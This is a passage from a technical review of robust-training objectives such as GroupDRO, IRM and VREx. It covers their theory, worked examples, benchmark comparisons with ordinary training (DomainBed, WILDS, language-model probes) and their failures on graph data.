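Most of the gain on the two image datasets comes from balancing the groups, which needs no minimax algorithm. GroupDRO itself clearly helps only on MultiNLI. GroupDRO's average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points below ERM's. The experimenters also needed group labels in the validation data to decide when to stop training.

The type of model also matters. In a simulated regression problem with three environments, Freni and colleagues measured how far several methods were from the ideal worst-case predictor. GroupDRO with a neural network had an error of 11.9, worse than the 7.0 of an ordinary random forest that ignored the environments. A random forest built to minimise the worst risk had an error of 2.3, so the objective was sound here and the problem was the network implementation.

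### Worst-case training as a reweighted ERM

Arjovsky and colleagues have a more basic objection. They consider any objective of the form max (Rᵉ(f) − r_e), where r_e is a baseline that can offset the noise in environment e. GroupDRO is the case where every baseline is zero. Under standard regularity conditions, they prove that there are non-negative weights λ_e for which the minimiser of this objective is a stationary point of

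Σₑ λ_e Rᵉ(f)

Worst-case training ends at a point where the slope of some weighted average of the environments' losses is zero, so ERM with those weights could also end there. If using a spurious feature lowers the loss on every mixture of the training environments, a model trained on the worst case will use it.

In the regression problem with a cause X₁ and an effect X₂, least squares puts a weight of 0.909 on X₂ in the environment with σ² = 10 and 0.952 in the one with σ² = 20. Any mixture of the two gives a weight in between. Every rule that combines the two features has a risk at least as high in the noisier environment as in the other, so GroupDRO in effect trains on the noisier environment alone and arrives at 0.952. ERM on equal amounts of data from both environments arrives at 0.938, so GroupDRO relies slightly more on the spurious feature X₂ than ERM does.

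Sagawa and colleagues show that when the loss is convex, some set of weights reproduces the worst-case solution. This equivalence with reweighting can fail for non-convex losses, including those of neural networks, because a stationary point need not be a minimum. In their example with two data points, the best worst-case loss is 0.6, but minimising any weighted average gives a worst-case loss of 1.0. Even where suitable weights exist, finding them means solving the worst-case problem first. The failure of upweighting on MultiNLI shows that an obvious choice of weights can work poorly.

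The proposition also does not rule out useful reweighting. For example, equal weights on the four Waterbirds groups remove the correlation between background and label. The objection applies when no mixture of the available groups can remove such a correlation, as in the following illustration.

### An illustration with error rates

Suppose a model must choose between two rules for Coloured MNIST, one using only the colour and the other only the digit. To keep the arithmetic simple, this illustration uses error rates instead of the smooth losses used in real training:

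| Rule | Error in environment 1 | Error in environment 2 | Average | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 10% | 20% | 15% | 20% | 0.0025 |
| Digit | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |

With the two environments as groups, the colour rule has both a lower average risk and a lower worst-case risk than the digit rule, so ERM and GroupDRO both select it. If the groups were instead combinations of label and colour, as in Waterbirds, the colour rule would misclassify every example in the mismatched groups, and GroupDRO would select the digit rule.

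The rules do differ in the variance column. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) writes VREx as the average risk plus β times the variance of the risks. The colour rule scores 0.15 + 0.0025β and the digit rule 0.25, so VREx chooses the digit rule once β exceeds 40. In the original VREx paper, Krueger and colleagues add the risks instead of averaging them, so the scores become 0.30 + 0.0025β and 0.50, and the threshold doubles to 80. Values of β from different implementations are therefore not directly comparable.

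### From interpolation to extrapolation

Krueger and colleagues arrived at the variance penalty by changing one detail of GroupDRO. GroupDRO considers weighted averages of the risks, with weights that sum to one and are never negative. This is *interpolation*, because every such average lies between the lowest risk and the highest. Their minimax version of risk extrapolation, MM-REx, lets the weights go below zero, down to a limit λ_min, while their sum stays at one. The worst case over all such weights has a closed form:

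MM-REx(f) = (1 − m λ_min) · max Rₑ(f) + λ_min · Σₑ Rₑ(f)

Every environment gets the weight λ_min except the one with the highest risk, which gets the remainder. Setting λ_min = 0 gives GroupDRO. Xie and colleagues note that ERM is also a special case, where every weight must equal 1/m. As λ_min falls towards minus infinity, only models with equal risks in all environments have a finite score.

Negative weights let MM-REx extrapolate beyond the training environments. In the illustration, weights of 2 on the second environment and −1 on the first give the colour rule a score of 2 × 20% − 10% = 30%, which is its error in an imagined environment where colour predicts the wrong label 30% of the time. The digit rule still scores 25%. The two rules tie at λ_min = −0.5, and MM-REx chooses the digit rule when λ_min is lower. With weights of 8 and −7, the colour rule scores 90%, which is its error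 in the reversed test environment of Coloured MNIST, even though no training environment resembles it.

Some extrapolations do not correspond to any real environment. For example, weights of 10 and −9 would require colour to be misleading 110% of the time. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method can involve negative probabilities, and they leave open how these affect the solutions.

### The variance penalty

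With two environments, MM-REx is the average risk plus a multiple of the absolute difference between the risks:

MM-REx(f) = ½(R₁ + R₂) + (½ − λ_min) · |R₁ − R₂|

The gradient of an absolute difference keeps its full strength until the risks are equal and then abruptly changes direction, so training can overshoot back and forth. A squared difference has a gradient that fades as the risks converge. Averaging the squared differences over all pairs of environments gives twice the variance, which leads to the objective that Krueger and colleagues recommend:

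VREx(f) = Σₑ Rₑ(f) + β · Var(R₁(f), …, R_m(f))

At β = 0, VREx is ERM with equally weighted environments. "Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)" reports that VREx was simpler, more stable and more effective than MM-REx, and suggests that its smoother gradients may be the reason.

VREx can deliberately increase a training risk. In the averaged form, its gradient gives environment e the weight

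(1/m) · [1 + 2β(Rₑ − R̄)]

where R̄ is the average risk. With β = 40 and the colour rule, the weights are −1.5 for the first environment and 2.5 for the second. Training then pushes the loss up where colour works best, which a method with non-negative weights can never do.

Xie and colleagues show that MM-REx equals the average risk plus a multiple of the standard deviation, so the step from MM-REx to the variance isn't exact. With more than two environments, the multiple depends on the model and the data. They therefore propose penalising the standard deviation with a weight of 1.96/√m for m environments. For the two environments in the illustration, the weight is 1.39, but the digit rule wins only when the weight is above 2. Their formula is meant to bound the average risk over environments drawn at random, which is a weaker goal than surviving a reversal.

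The variance also limits the worst training risk. *ProME* (2026), a paper on inferring environments when the data do not identify them, includes the bound

worst risk ≤ average risk + √((m − 1) · variance)

For the colour rule, this gives 15% + 5% = 20%, which is exactly its worst error. Lowering both the average and the variance therefore limits the worst error, which GroupDRO minimises, but the bound applies only to the listed environments.

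### When equal risks reveal the cause

Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks can identify the causes of the label in a linear system. If a rule gives an input the wrong coefficient, fixing that input at a chosen value leaves the rule's risk unchanged only when the value solves a quadratic equation. A quadratic has at most two solutions, so fixing each input at three different values is enough to detect any wrong coefficient, which means 30 environments for ten inputs.

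The proof assumes that the noise in the label doesn't change between environments. If it does, equalising the risks can select the wrong feature. In the regression problem with σ² of 10 and 20, the rule "predict X₂" has a risk of 1 in both environments, because X₂ differs from Y only by noise of variance 1, while the causal rule has risks of 10 and 20. As β grows, the VREx solution approaches using X₂ alone, with a weight of 1, so it relies on the spurious feature even more than ERM or GroupDRO does. IRM can handle changes in the noise because it compares the best prediction in each environment, not the size of the remaining errors. Krueger and colleagues tried subtracting the variance of the label from each risk to correct for the noise, but this did not work.

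### Experiments with VREx

On the original Coloured MNIST, VREx reached 68.7% accuracy in the test environment and MM-REx 66.1%, about the same as IRM. GroupDRO reached only 22.3%, not far above ERM, as the illustration would suggest. Krueger and colleagues reused the settings from the IRM experiment, so these results also depend on having seen the test environment. When they chose settings using only the training environments, in the DomainBed benchmark suite, VREx averaged 52.1% on Coloured MNIST across the possible test environments, against 52.0% for ERM. It was also within one percentage point of ERM on the three natural-image datasets they tried.

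Krueger and colleagues' main claim against IRM is that it has no advantage over ERM under covariate shift. The risks can still differ between environments in this case, because a model with limited capacity or data may fit common inputs well and rare ones badly. VREx then gives more weight to the environments where the model does worst. GroupDRO does this too, but Krueger and colleagues argue that only their method combines this robustness with the ability to find invariant features.

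To test the claim that VREx can cope where IRM fails, they made three versions of Coloured MNIST in which the training environments also differed in the mix of classes, the mix of digits or the shades of colour. VREx beat IRM in all three with the standard settings. They then tried 340 random configurations at each level of imbalance. At strong imbalances, IRM never did better than guessing, while the risk-extrapolation methods did so in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials at the levels they highlight. These results support the claim, but most configurations still failed. The version with different mixes of classes also changes P(Y), so it doesn't test covariate shift alone.

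A more convincing test used simulated robots. Krueger and colleagues gave learning agents extra inputs that copied part of the robot's state, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other, and 3 in the test environment. They tuned the methods on one task, balancing a pole on a cart, and evaluated them on two others, walking and spinning an object. VREx outperformed both ERM and IRM over ten runs.

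Like GroupDRO, VREx struggles with networks that memorise the training data. Krueger and colleagues trained a network on Coloured MNIST with ERM alone and found that both the VREx and IRMv1 penalties eventually fell towards zero. The penalty has to start before that point, but not so early that the network settles on a constant prediction. In their experiments, the best time to start it was when the gap between training and validation accuracy began to widen. This can be detected without test data, but the finding comes from a single dataset.

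A penalty that is too strong also lowers accuracy. Xie and colleagues trained on three styles of image from the PACS dataset, holding out art paintings, and measured the lowest accuracy among all four styles. When they raised the penalty weight from 1 to 100, this accuracy fell from 87.3% to 72.6% with IRM, but only from 87.2% to 84.2% with VREx.

### How each objective suppresses a shortcut

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, explain such differences with Landau theory, which physicists use to describe how a magnet loses its magnetisation as it warms. The theory expands the magnet's energy in powers of the magnetisation near zero. Wang and colleagues replace the magnetisation with the model's reliance on a shortcut, and the temperature with the penalty weight. If an objective works, little reliance remains, so the lowest-power terms should determine what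 happens.

In their simplest case, the model multiplies one feature X by a coefficient b. Its risk in environment e is

Rₑ(b) = constant − cₑ b + ½ qₑ b²

where cₑ measures how strongly the feature goes with the label and qₑ is the average of X². The coefficient b is itself the product of two parameters, as in a small network. A penalty of second order in those parameters can remove a feature entirely at some finite strength. A penalty that starts at fourth order, which means b², only shrinks it.

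GroupDRO changes the weights on the risks and adds no penalty. The model's reliance on a shortcut falls at first, then levels off above zero if the shortcut still predicts the label well enough in the mixture where the weights settle. This happens with the colour rule, which is right 80% of the time even in its worst training environment. GroupDRO therefore protects against changes in the proportions of known groups, but it can remove a shortcut only if those groups include cases where the shortcut fails.

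The leading term of the VREx penalty is b² times the variance of cₑ, provided the environments are equally hard for a model that ignores the feature. Reliance on a varying feature shrinks steadily as β grows but doesn't reach zero at any finite β. VREx is therefore suited to larger versions of the shifts seen in training, including shifts in the inputs, as long as the environments have similar noise.

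The IRMv1 penalty is the average of (−cₑb + qₑb²)². For a perfectly stable feature, it is zero at b = 0 and at the feature's best coefficient, but positive in between. A strong penalty can therefore trap a model near b = 0 before it has learned even the stable feature, which fits the practice of raising λ late. Wang and colleagues predict that reliance under IRM changes unevenly, with sharp drops at high penalty weights. However, IRM can protect against a changing link between feature and label even where the noise differs.

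Experiments with small networks, including one built on MNIST digits, reproduced the levelling-off with GroupDRO, the steady decline with VREx and the uneven path with IRM. Wang and colleagues controlled which features were stable, so the experiments do not show how well the theory applies to networks that must learn their own features. With 256 examples per environment instead of 8,192, rising penalties began to damage the stable features sooner, and accuracy on shifted data improved only where those features survived.

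## The case for ordinary training: why the objectives can fail to beat ERM

Sceptics accept that ERM fails when the shortcuts it has learned stop working. They doubt that IRM, VREx and GroupDRO do any better, partly because bad models can satisfy these objectives and the methods' advantage over ERM tends to disappear in careful comparisons.

### When the penalty makes things worse

Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 can fail on their two-bit version of Coloured MNIST. In the original problem the digit is a weaker signal than the colour, but they made it the stronger one. The digit is wrong 10% of the time in every environment, while the colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Their idealised IRMv1 has unlimited data and an infinite penalty weight, so the gradient must be exactly zero in each training environment.

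| Method | Prediction: digit +1, colour +1 | Prediction: digit +1, colour −1 | Loss, colour 20% wrong | Loss, colour 25% wrong | Test loss, colour 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Idealised IRMv1 | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

When the digit signal is −1, the predictions are the same with the signs reversed. IRMv1 relies on the colour even more than ERM does. This reliance harms only the models' confidence, because every prediction in the table has the same sign as the digit signal. All three models still classify 90% of the test examples correctly.

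The cause is the scalar classifier. Full IRM requires that no function of the features could improve the predictions in any environment, whereas IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying all the predictions by one number would help. Let a be the prediction when both signals are +1, and b the prediction when the digit is +1 and the colour is −1. In an environment where the colour is wrong with probability β, the gradient is zero when

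a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1)

Each side is a straight line in β. If the lines meet at both 0.2 and 0.25, they coincide everywhere, which requires

(a − b) · (1 − 0.8(a + b)) = 0

This condition holds when a = b, which means the model ignores the colour and predicts either 0 or 0.8. It also holds when a + b = 1.25, which has nothing to do with invariance and gives predictions of 0.956 and 0.294, in either order.

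In the first training environment, the average label is 0.946 when both signals are +1 and 0.385 when only the colour is −1. The IRMv1 model's predictions are slightly too high in the first case, which is common, and much too low in the second, which is rare. The two errors cancel in the gradient. A classifier that could adjust its predictions for the two cases separately would correct both errors.

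IRMv1 selects the zero-gradient solution with the lowest training loss, which here is a bad one. Adding environments of the same kind doesn't rule it out, because the equation already holds for every β. It changes the choice only if it raises the colour's average error rate to about 0.29 or more. Increasing λ doesn't help either, because it increases reliance on the colour. The original demonstration of IRM didn't reveal this problem because the extra solutions exist only if the digit predicts the label wrongly less than about 14.6% of the time, and in that demonstration the rate was 25%.

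The failure was milder with real images and neural networks. Across 100 random configurations, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer when Kamath and colleagues used a network that processes the greyscale image and the overall colour separately.

Defenders can reply that this is a fault of IRMv1, since full IRM solves the problem correctly. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) supports this reply with results from a related objective, MRI-v1. In two versions of Coloured MNIST, MRI-v1's best test risks were 0.64 and 0.29, close to an ideal model's 0.58 and 0.24. IRMv1 with the usual penalty had a risk of 0.69 in both, the same as a model that always gives each class a probability of 50%. A better optimiser lowered IRMv1's risk to 0.47 in one version but made no difference in the other.

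The reply is only a partial defence of full IRM. Kamath and colleagues also describe a problem with two features, either of which gives an invariant predictor on its own. One predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The other has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments from −1/6 to 1/3. If θ is negative in every training environment, IRM picks the predictor whose loss varies, and at θ = 1/3 that predictor is no better than always answering zero. The difference in loss is small, but the example shows that an invariant predictor can still be the wrong choice.

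### More spurious features than environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) criticises the full IRM objective. Its analysis assumes unlimited data and a label of +1 or −1. Every feature follows a normal distribution whose mean changes sign with the label. The variance and the size of the mean are the same in every environment for the invariant features, but may differ between environments for the spurious ones. The model receives some mixture of all the features and has to recover the invariant ones.

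If the mixture is linear, IRM is guaranteed to find the ideal predictor only when the number of training environments E exceeds the number of spurious features dₑ. With dₑ environments or fewer, some representation uses spurious features, satisfies IRM's constraint and has lower training risk than the ideal predictor.

For example, suppose that grass and sunlight are both spurious signs of a cow, each with variance 1. In one country grass has a mean of 2 and sunlight a mean of 1, and in another these means are swapped, so their sum has a mean of 3 in both. The best weight for a normally distributed feature is twice its mean divided by its variance, so the sum has the same best weight in both countries and passes IRM's test.

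A third country where both means are 1 would expose it. Each new environment adds one equation that a combination of spurious features has to satisfy. Some combination satisfies all the equations as long as there are at least as many features as equations and the means are linearly independent.

Such a combination can also be very accurate in training. If the animal's shape has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, a rule based on shape alone is wrong 15.9% of the time, while a rule based on grass plus sunlight is wrong 1.7%. In a country where both links are reversed, the grass-and-sunlight rule is wrong 98.3% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove more generally that, with too few environments, a predictor built only from spurious features can satisfy IRM and beat the ideal predictor in training.

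*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* shows that, in the linear case, IRM needs fewer environments than Arjovsky's theorem requires. With ten inputs, half of them spurious, six environments are enough instead of eight. The paper also shows that IRM can fail with fewer than that, which Arjovsky and colleagues did not establish. Most image datasets probably still have too few environments to meet this weaker requirement.

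### Invariance that ends with the training data

In the linear case, at least, enough environments solve the problem. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that this intuition fails when the mixture and the representation can be nonlinear, as in a neural network. They construct a representation that behaves in two different ways:

- Near the training data, it outputs only the invariant features.
- Everywhere else, it outputs all the features, and the classifier on top uses them as ERM would.

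"Near" means inside a ball around the centre of each class in each training environment. With 100 spurious features of variance 1, most examples lie about 10 units from their centre, because small deviations in 100 directions add up. A ball of radius about 14 contains all but roughly four in a million. The penalty depends only on the training data, so it is close to zero, and no sample of realistic size could distinguish this model from the ideal one.

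When a new environment's centre lies well outside those balls, almost all of its examples fall in the region where the model behaves like ERM. If the spurious links also reverse strongly enough in that environment, the model is wrong on about 97% of the examples or more. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to VREx and similar objectives. Training environments that covered the whole space of spurious features would prevent the failure, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ERM would then generalise just as well.

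The theorem proves that such a model exists and that the objectives fail to exclude it, but it does not show that gradient descent finds it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can in effect memorise them. Ahuja and colleagues had already argued that IRM needs overlap to have any advantage. Rosenfeld and colleagues themselves suggest that restricting the complexity of the representation might help. So the theory leaves open how often the failure happens in practice.

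### DomainBed: the same tuning budget for everyone

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, suspected that many published gains over ERM came from unequal effort. Their benchmark suite, DomainBed, gives fourteen algorithms the same treatment on seven image datasets. For each algorithm and each test environment, they tried 20 random configurations and kept the one with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. They ran the whole study three times, which meant training 58,000 models. These are the average test accuracies in per cent:

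| Dataset | What differs between environments | ERM | IRM | VREx | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Link between colour and label | 51.5 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 52.1 |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digits | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 77.5 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 76.7 |
| PACS | Style of picture | 85.5 | 83.5 | 84.9 | 84.4 |
| Office-Home | Style of picture | 66.5 | 64.3 | 66.4 | 66.0 |
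| Terra Incognita | Location of wildlife cameras | 46.1 | 47.6 | 46.4 | 43.2 |
| DomainNet | Style of picture | 40.9 | 33.9 | 33.6 | 33.3 |
| Average | | 66.6 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 64.8 |

The best of the fourteen algorithms, CORAL, averaged 67.5%. It penalises differences between environments in the mean and covariance of the features. No algorithm beat ERM by more than a point, and no improvement was statistically significant. (Choosing the settings on test data restored much of the lead of IRM and VREx on Coloured MNIST, but ERM still had a higher average than all three objectives.)

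The averages make the three objectives look slightly worse than they are, because most of the deficit comes from DomainNet. Without it, VREx averages 71.0%, ERM 70.9%, IRM 70.6% and GroupDRO 70.1%, so "no better than ERM" is a fairer summary than "worse". The comparison itself also makes a near-tie more likely, because a search over settings can find ones where an algorithm behaves like ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that most of the algorithms have such settings, for example a penalty weight close to zero.

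Changing the network mattered more than changing the objective. Replacing a ResNet-18 image network with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy by 3.7 points. *ERM++* (2023) went further in improving ERM. Among other changes, it uses validation data to decide how long to train, then trains again with that data included. On five DomainBed datasets, ERM++ beat two leading specialised methods, MIRO and DiWA, by about a point. The same techniques also improved those methods, but the improved DiWA did not beat ERM++.

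### WILDS: shifts from real applications

DomainBed contains cartoons and rotated digits, and its makers themselves ask whether these are the right datasets. Anyone who needed to classify cartoons would simply label some cartoons. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets from practical problems instead, with the help of specialists in each field. They compared ERM with IRM and GroupDRO, but did not test VREx. The measure differs between datasets, and higher is better in every row:

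| Dataset | Environments | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (animal species) | Cameras | 31.0 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 (tumours) | Hospitals | 70.3 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 (genetic changes in cells) | Experimental batches | 29.9 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA (molecular activity) | Scaffolds | 27.2 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat (wheat heads) | Places and times | 51.2 | – | 47.9 |
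| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Demographic groups mentioned | 56.0 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW (land use) | Years and regions | 32.3 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap (wealth) | Countries, rural or urban | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | Reviewers | 53.8 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 (code completion) | Code repositories | 67.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

GroupDRO did worse than ERM on nine of the ten datasets, and IRM did worse than ERM on eight of nine. Some of the gaps are large, but others mean little, such as those on Camelyon17, where results varied by six to eight points between runs of the same method. A shortage of environments does not fully explain the results, since iWildCam has 323 cameras and Py150 has more than 8,000 repositories.

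CivilComments is the exception. It is the only pure case of *subpopulation shift*, where the test groups also occur in the training data and the score is the accuracy in the worst group. The other datasets all involve some environments that are absent from training. Sagawa and colleagues designed GroupDRO for subpopulation shift, and on CivilComments it raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points over ERM, to 70.0%. This is still far below the 92.2% that ERM achieves on average over all comments. Koh and colleagues attribute IRM's gain to their implementation, which samples the minority group more often, so the gain is not evidence for the invariance penalty.

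### Could ERM have lost?

Defenders can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that an objective that removes shortcuts can beat ERM only where ERM relies on a harmful shortcut, and many benchmarks may not contain one. In the first version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concede that in datasets other than Coloured MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably carries no information about how images map to labels. This is covariate shift, where IRM has little advantage over ERM.

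A model that relies on a harmful shortcut should do better in distribution (ID) and worse out of distribution (OOD) than a model that doesn't. If ID and OOD accuracy instead rise together across models, the benchmark contains no such trade-off, and ERM is very hard to beat because it is trained for high ID accuracy. DomainBed looks like such a benchmark, since Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that standard techniques for improving ID accuracy were also very effective at improving OOD accuracy. ERM already scores 98% on Rotated MNIST, which leaves little to gain.

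WILDS is stronger evidence against ERM, which does lose a lot of accuracy there. On Camelyon17, its accuracy falls from 93.2% on the training hospitals to 70.3% on a new one. But Koh and colleagues chose the datasets for the size of the drop, whatever its cause. A new hospital may prepare its slides differently, which makes the images unfamiliar without making any feature learned in training misleading. In that case, removing spurious features would not help.

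This defence also weakens the case for using the objectives. If realistic datasets seldom contain a shortcut that varies visibly between the training environments and then fails in the test, few users need an objective that removes such shortcuts.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that datasets such as Coloured MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds favour methods like IRM, VREx and GroupDRO because the spurious signal is simple and shifts strongly, whereas DomainBed-style shifts are subtle and spread over many dimensions. Even on Coloured MNIST, it reports only modest gains for IRM over ERM. With 500 training examples, OOD accuracy was 72.0% for IRM and 69.0% for ERM. With 2,000, it was 91.0% for IRM and 90.0% for ERM, compared with 93.0% for a model trained on greyscale images.

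*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) uses a harsher version of Coloured MNIST and finds a clearer ranking. The worst-case risk was about 0.95 for ERM, 0.90 for GroupDRO and 0.65 for IRM. IRM can therefore still clearly beat the other two when the problem contains the fault it was designed to correct, though a risk of 0.65 is still too high to be safe.

The ranking can also depend on how strong the shift is. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) compares ERM with more than 20 other algorithms, including all three objectives, on handwritten digits with ten increasing levels of noise. Some algorithms were much better than ERM under heavy noise and much worse under light noise. ERM did worst under the heaviest noise, apparently because it relied on small local details that noise easily destroys. A single step up in noise could lower the best models' accuracy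 by more than ten points. Most benchmarks, including DomainBed and WILDS, test each kind of shift at a more or less fixed strength. A tie on them therefore doesn't rule out a difference at another strength, but it also gives no reason to expect one in the objectives' favour.

### Tests on language-model representations

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, ran the comparison on the internal activations of language models. They trained *probes*, linear classifiers that predict from the activations whether a text has some property. An ordinary probe uses logistic regression on the pooled data, which is ERM. One task is to tell whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and the environments are simple sentences and sentences with a relative clause. Another is to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the environments are direct requests and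 requests disguised by role-play or similar tricks.

In training, 95% of the singular subjects were in simple sentences and 95% of the plural ones in complex sentences, and similarly for the requests. In the hardest test, Karlekar and colleagues reversed this link. The accuracies in per cent were:

| Task and model | Ordinary probe | IRM | VREx | GroupDRO | CARE, shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
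| Grammar, GPT-2, layer 10 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 22.3 | 13.2 | 84.5 |
| Grammar, GPT-2, layer 11 | 31.3 | 34.1 | 41.5 | 24.2 | 82.6 |
| Grammar, Gemma-2B | 9.2 | 8.9 | 8.7 | 10.9 | 68.5 |
| Grammar, Ministral-3B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 79.4 |
| Harm, Gemma-2B | 46.5 | 47.5 | 47.0 | 47.1 | 81.5 |
| Harm, Qwen2.5-7B, layer 10 | 33.6 | 29.5 | 33.2 | 32.6 | 44.5 |
| Harm, Qwen2.5-7B, layer 15 | 37.2 | 30.7 | 40.8 | 35.7 | 51.5 |

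ERM was certainly beatable here and did badly, but the three objectives also did badly. Averaged over the seven rows, the ERM probe scored 26.3%, IRM 25.8%, VREx 28.8% and GroupDRO 24.5%.

Much of this comes from how the environments were defined, because the shortcut in these tasks is the environment itself, the type of sentence. With equal numbers of each label, a probe that detects only sentence type is wrong 5% of the time in both training environments, so its worst risk is low and the variance of its risks is zero. If its confidence matches its accuracy, the IRMv1 penalty is also zero. A probe can therefore satisfy all three objectives without using grammar. GroupDRO might have done better with groups defined by both label and sentence type, as in Waterbirds, because the shortcut fails completely in two of those four groups.

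The last column gives the scores for CARE, the method that Karlekar and colleagues propose, trained on the same data. CARE learns one direction shared by all environments plus a separate correction for each, but these scores use only the shared direction, which is a linear probe like the others. So a much better single direction existed, and the three objectives did not find it. They may still be useful as part of another method. In seven of ten settings, the version of CARE chosen on validation data included a VREx or GroupDRO-style penalty, although that data came from the training distribution.

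A third task, recognising toxic statements about different groups of people, gave mixed results when the share of each group changed. With GPT-2, probes trained with the three objectives scored 2.5 to 6 points below the ordinary probe on average, but with Ministral-3B they scored 2 to 3 points above it. Karlekar and colleagues also tested the Gemma-2B harm probes on WildGuard, a separate dataset, with labels and request styles balanced. The ordinary probe scored 65.7%, GroupDRO 65.8%, IRM 66.3% and VREx 66.5%, while CARE's shared direction scored 79.7%.

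## The case for invariance methods designed for graphs

Many graph researchers accept that IRM and VREx often fail to beat ERM, but still think invariance is the right aim. They blame the failures on these objectives being suited to separate examples, whereas the nodes of a graph are linked. A model that predicts a paper's subject from the papers around it has to learn which features to rely on and how far along the citations to gather them. IRM and VREx penalise differences in the loss between environments, but the loss can be a poor guide to the right distance.

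### Labels that depend on the neighbourhood

*Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* makes this argument with a simple model of the data. Every node has an invariant feature X₁ and a spurious feature X₂. In environment e, the labels and the spurious feature arise as follows:

Yᵉ = (Ãᵉ)ᵏ X₁ + noise

X₂ᵉ = (Ãᵉ)ᵐ Yᵉ + noise + εᵉ

Each X or Y stands for the values of all the nodes. Multiplying by the matrix Ãᵉ performs one round of message passing, here a weighted sum. The label therefore depends on X₁ at nodes up to k links ("hops") away. The spurious feature reflects the labels of nodes up to m links away, plus a disturbance εᵉ that varies with the environment. The graph can also vary, which is why Ã carries the superscript e.

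Wu and colleagues use a similar model and give citation networks as an example. A paper's venue is an invariant clue to its field, while its citation index is a spurious clue because it depends on both the field and the environment.

The network in this analysis predicts

θ₁ · (X₁ gathered over s rounds) + θ₂ · (X₂, gathered in the same way over its own number of rounds)

The network learns the coefficients θ₁ and θ₂ and the weights that determine how far it gathers features. The ideal solution is θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = 0 and s = k, so that the network ignores the spurious feature and gathers the invariant one over the right distance.

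Without a graph, the model reduces to Y = X₁ + noise and X₂ = Y + noise + ε, and both IRMv1 and VREx can find the solution with θ₂ = 0. The paper proves that their solutions are no longer unique when there is a graph, and that some have θ₂ ≠ 0. It proves the same for a version with covariate shift, in which X₂ has no connection with the label.

### Gathering over the wrong distance

The proof for IRMv1 turns on what happens when s differs from k. The penalty is zero only if no rescaling of the predictions would lower the risk in any environment. For a network that already ignores the spurious feature, this requires

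θ₁² · ‖(Ãᵉ)ˢ X₁‖² − θ₁ · ((Ãᵉ)ᵏ X₁)ᵀ((Ãᵉ)ˢ X₁) = 0

in every environment. The first term contains the squared size of what the network gathers. The second contains a cross term, which measures how well this matches what actually determines the labels. Apart from θ₁ = 0, the only solution is

θ₁ = cross term / square term

If s = k, the two terms are equal and θ₁ is 1 everywhere. Otherwise the ratio depends on the graph. As an invented example, suppose the cross term is 2 and the square term is 4 in one environment, so the best coefficient is 0.5. In another environment the terms are 3 and 4, so the best coefficient is 0.75. No single non-zero coefficient satisfies both conditions, so IRMv1 penalises the network even though it uses only the invariant feature.

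A three-node graph shows where such differences come from. The nodes in the chain A–B–C have features 3, 0 and −3, and each round replaces a node's value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values. The values become 1.5, 0 and −1.5 after one round, and 0.75, 0 and −0.75 after two. If the labels depend on one round but the network performs two, it has to multiply its result by 2. In a second environment, where every node links only to nodes with the same value, averaging changes nothing and the right multiplier is 1.

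Training may not correct a wrong gathering distance. A graph convolutional network (GCN) gathers over a fixed number of rounds, so it cannot recover if that number is wrong. A graph attention network (GAT) is more flexible because it learns how much weight to give each neighbour. But the proof identifies settings of these weights at which their gradients are zero whenever the gradients of θ₁ and θ₂ are zero. If the network reaches such a point with s ≠ k and θ₂ ≠ 0, no gradient moves it towards the right distance. The argument for VREx is similar, although θ₂ = 0 remains one of the possible solutions.

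The theorem shows that bad solutions exist, but not that training must end at one. It also covers only linear networks, and its proof minimises the IRMv1 and VREx penalties alone, without the average risk that both objectives include. The average risk helps to choose among solutions with the same penalty, and it might favour either the right distance or the spurious feature, which does help to predict the training labels.

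Wu and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. In their version, labels depend on a single round of averaging, and they prove that minimising the variance of the risks gives exactly θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0. ERM instead gives

θ₁ = (1 + σ²)/(2 + σ²), θ₂ = 1/(2 + σ²)

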